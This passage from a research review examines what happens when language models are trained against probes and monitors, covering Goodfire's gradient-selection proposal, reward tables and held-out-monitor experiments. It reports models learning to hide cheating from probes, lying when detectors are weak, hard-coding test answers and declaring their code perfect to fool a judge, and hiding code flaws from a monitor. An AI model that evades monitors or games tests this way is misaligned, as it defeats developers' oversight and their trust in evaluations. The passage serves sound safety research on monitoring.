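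In a later footnote, Byrnes concedes that if a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm happens to occur, the reward will make it more common. Wong and colleagues observed this when their model found kinds of cheating that the probe missed. A frozen reader has the same problem. Byrnes also says that language models don't separate beliefs from desires as brains do, so his proposal is a research direction and not a method developers can use now.

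### Intentional design and its critics

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretation earlier, just before the model learns from an example. Its example is a set of texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on these texts teaches the model both arithmetic and pirate speech, but a developer may want only the arithmetic.

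The first step is to find out what an example would teach. Goodfire uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many separate directions, which researchers then label. For direction $d_k$, the score is

$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{k,t}\,(d_k \cdot g_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_{k,t}$ is how active the direction is at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient there, the change in activations that training asks for. A large score for a direction labelled "pirate speech" means that the example bears strongly on it. In Goodfire's example, the gradient also affected directions for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach. The developer, or a language model following written principles, would then choose which changes to accept.

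Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech. Goodfire says that the model finds another way to learn it, because the data still reward it. The deletion can look like a partial success when it has only slowed learning. Suppose the named direction accounts for 80% of the speed at which the model learns pirate speech, and unnamed directions account for the rest. Deleting the named direction then makes learning five times slower. When ordinary training would have taught 90% of the habit, the restricted model has learned only 37%, but it reaches 90% after five times as many steps.

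Goodfire's principle is therefore to avoid opposing what a model would learn through gradient descent. In its essay, Goodfire says that some algorithms can select among these lessons without being circumvented. It lists earlier methods that inspired them but doesn't describe an algorithm that readers could check. Its main evidence that training can resist optimization pressure is the hallucination experiment. That experiment used one 12-billion-parameter model and a score as the reward, so it is weak evidence that selecting among the components of a gradient would work.

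Critics reply that the choice is only as reliable as the list of components. Training pressure shifts to any components the list omits or mislabels, and the model can still learn the unwanted behavior through them. Even Steerling-8B, which its developers built around named concepts, has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Byrnes allows an exception if interpretation becomes complete enough to reveal every problematic thought, but he considers this unlikely. Goodfire acknowledges that a component's meaning can drift during training, leaving the tools out of date.

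This dispute is about causal Goodhart, and the relevant measurement is the behaviour itself. Someone could train a model on pirate arithmetic with the selection method, continue well past the point where ordinary training has taught the habit, and count how often the model talks like a pirate on new questions. A rate that stayed low would support Goodfire, while a slow rise would support the critics. Pirate speech doesn't help with arithmetic, so the test would be harder to pass for a habit that helps the model do its task.

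### How strongly the task rewards what the probe suppresses

Another view is that the danger depends on how much the task rewards the suppressed feature. Training puts little pressure on a model to hide a habit it can easily do without, but much more pressure to hide cheating from the same probe if cheating is the only way to get a high reward.

In a simplified version, the model can work honestly, misbehave openly or hide its misbehaviour. Honest work earns nothing extra. Open misbehaviour earns a bonus but incurs the probe's penalty. Hidden misbehaviour earns the bonus without the penalty, minus whatever reward the model loses by hiding it.

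| Bonus for misbehaving | Cost of hiding it | Probe's penalty | Most rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Honest work |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Open misbehaviour |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Hidden misbehaviour |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Honest work |

Honesty scores best only when the bonus is smaller than both the penalty and the reward lost by hiding. With one task, the danger therefore appears abruptly when the bonus passes the smaller of the two. Over many tasks with different bonuses, it would grow gradually, as it did with the varied population of sellers. The second and third rows also show how a heavier penalty can turn visible misbehaviour into hidden misbehaviour. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that the effect of a small penalty depends on whether the original training already favoured passing or failing the test.

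The most direct evidence concerns written reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract in which Kaufmann and colleagues sort rewards on the chain of thought by whether they agree with the reward on the output, are unrelated to it or conflict with it. They found that only conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. The same post describes an experiment by FAR, an AI safety organization, in which human labellers preferred lies that a detector missed. The trained models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. A strong KL penalty or a different training method could also produce honesty. A better detector makes hiding harder, so a sharp change like this fits the table.

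Representational drift can make it very easy for a model to evade a probe, so even a small bonus may be enough to cause evasion. A frozen reader makes evasion harder because it rules out drift.

A developer can estimate the bonus by training without the probe and comparing the rewards for honest and dishonest answers. Measuring how difficult it is for the model to hide is harder, since that depends on the easiest method the model can find. In the adversarial variant, the estimate of the bonus fails too, because a scheming model gains something from evasion that the task reward doesn't include.

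### Training on some readings and holding others back

Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, wants developers to keep at least one test that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training, and slower tools to examine the finished model. The slower tools include *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

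The two groups of probes need to miss different things. Suppose that a training probe and a held-back probe each miss 10% of cheating answers. If their misses are independent, the held-back probe catches 90% of the cheating that gets past the training probe. If they tend to miss the same answers, it might catch only 50%. Two probes fitted to the same faulty labels could do much worse, since they would share the labels' errors. Goodfire accepts that the groups can't be fully independent if their tools share an assumption about how models encode concepts.

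Low overlap before training isn't enough, because training can change it. In *Held-out monitors*, researchers at Aether Research rewarded Qwen3-8B for passing programming tests that it could cheat by hard-coding the answers. They penalized it using either a probe or a language model that judged its text, and tracked the detectors not used in training. Training against the weaker judges tended to damage the probes, and training against a probe damaged the judges, although the error bars were wide. Training against a strong judge improved most of the other detectors. The probes were frozen readers, so drift can't explain the damage.

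In one run, the model learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which fooled the weak judge it was trained against. A strong, held-out judge rated honest answers as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The team advises developers to have a specific reason to believe that a held-out detector will still work after training. It also stresses that the results come from one small model and one environment, so they show that the damage can spread but not how often it would in a larger model.

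Schoen's sequence of checks has a similar weakness. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* reports that training against a monitor that read only the outputs also lowered the scores of a monitor that read the reasoning. This happened in every environment tested whenever the output monitor's score fell and the task reward rose.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that developers could plausibly train on all their detectors if these were diverse enough. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to hide flaws in code from a monitor of either its output or its reasoning, but couldn't use its reasoning to evade both at once. This is encouraging evidence about text monitors, but developers would still need a separate check, because if they trained on every detector, they would have no independent way to see whether the training had worked.

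Held-back readings also become less reliable with use. In the Qwen experiment, detectors that degraded mostly did so over time, so checking them during training could give early warning. But each decision based on a check selects for models that pass it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can also accidentally put optimization pressure on held-back properties, then trust evaluations that have become misleading. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes allowing training on readings but forbidding any capability training during or after it, in case the model relearns the bad behaviour in a form the readings don't detect.

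Even discarding failed models can exhaust a test. MacDermott's 50% assumes that each new idea has its own independent chance of working. A commenter objected that the ideas are probably correlated, and MacDermott agreed that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the lab's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. With the same test as before, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned depends on how many failed before it:

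| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% |

A lab that keeps retrying will eventually get a pass whether or not its ideas work, so its overall chance of an aligned model is 10%, the same as with no test. Real ideas probably fall between this case and full independence. A developer therefore needs to record every failed attempt along with the final pass, including any version it dropped because a held-back probe looked bad.
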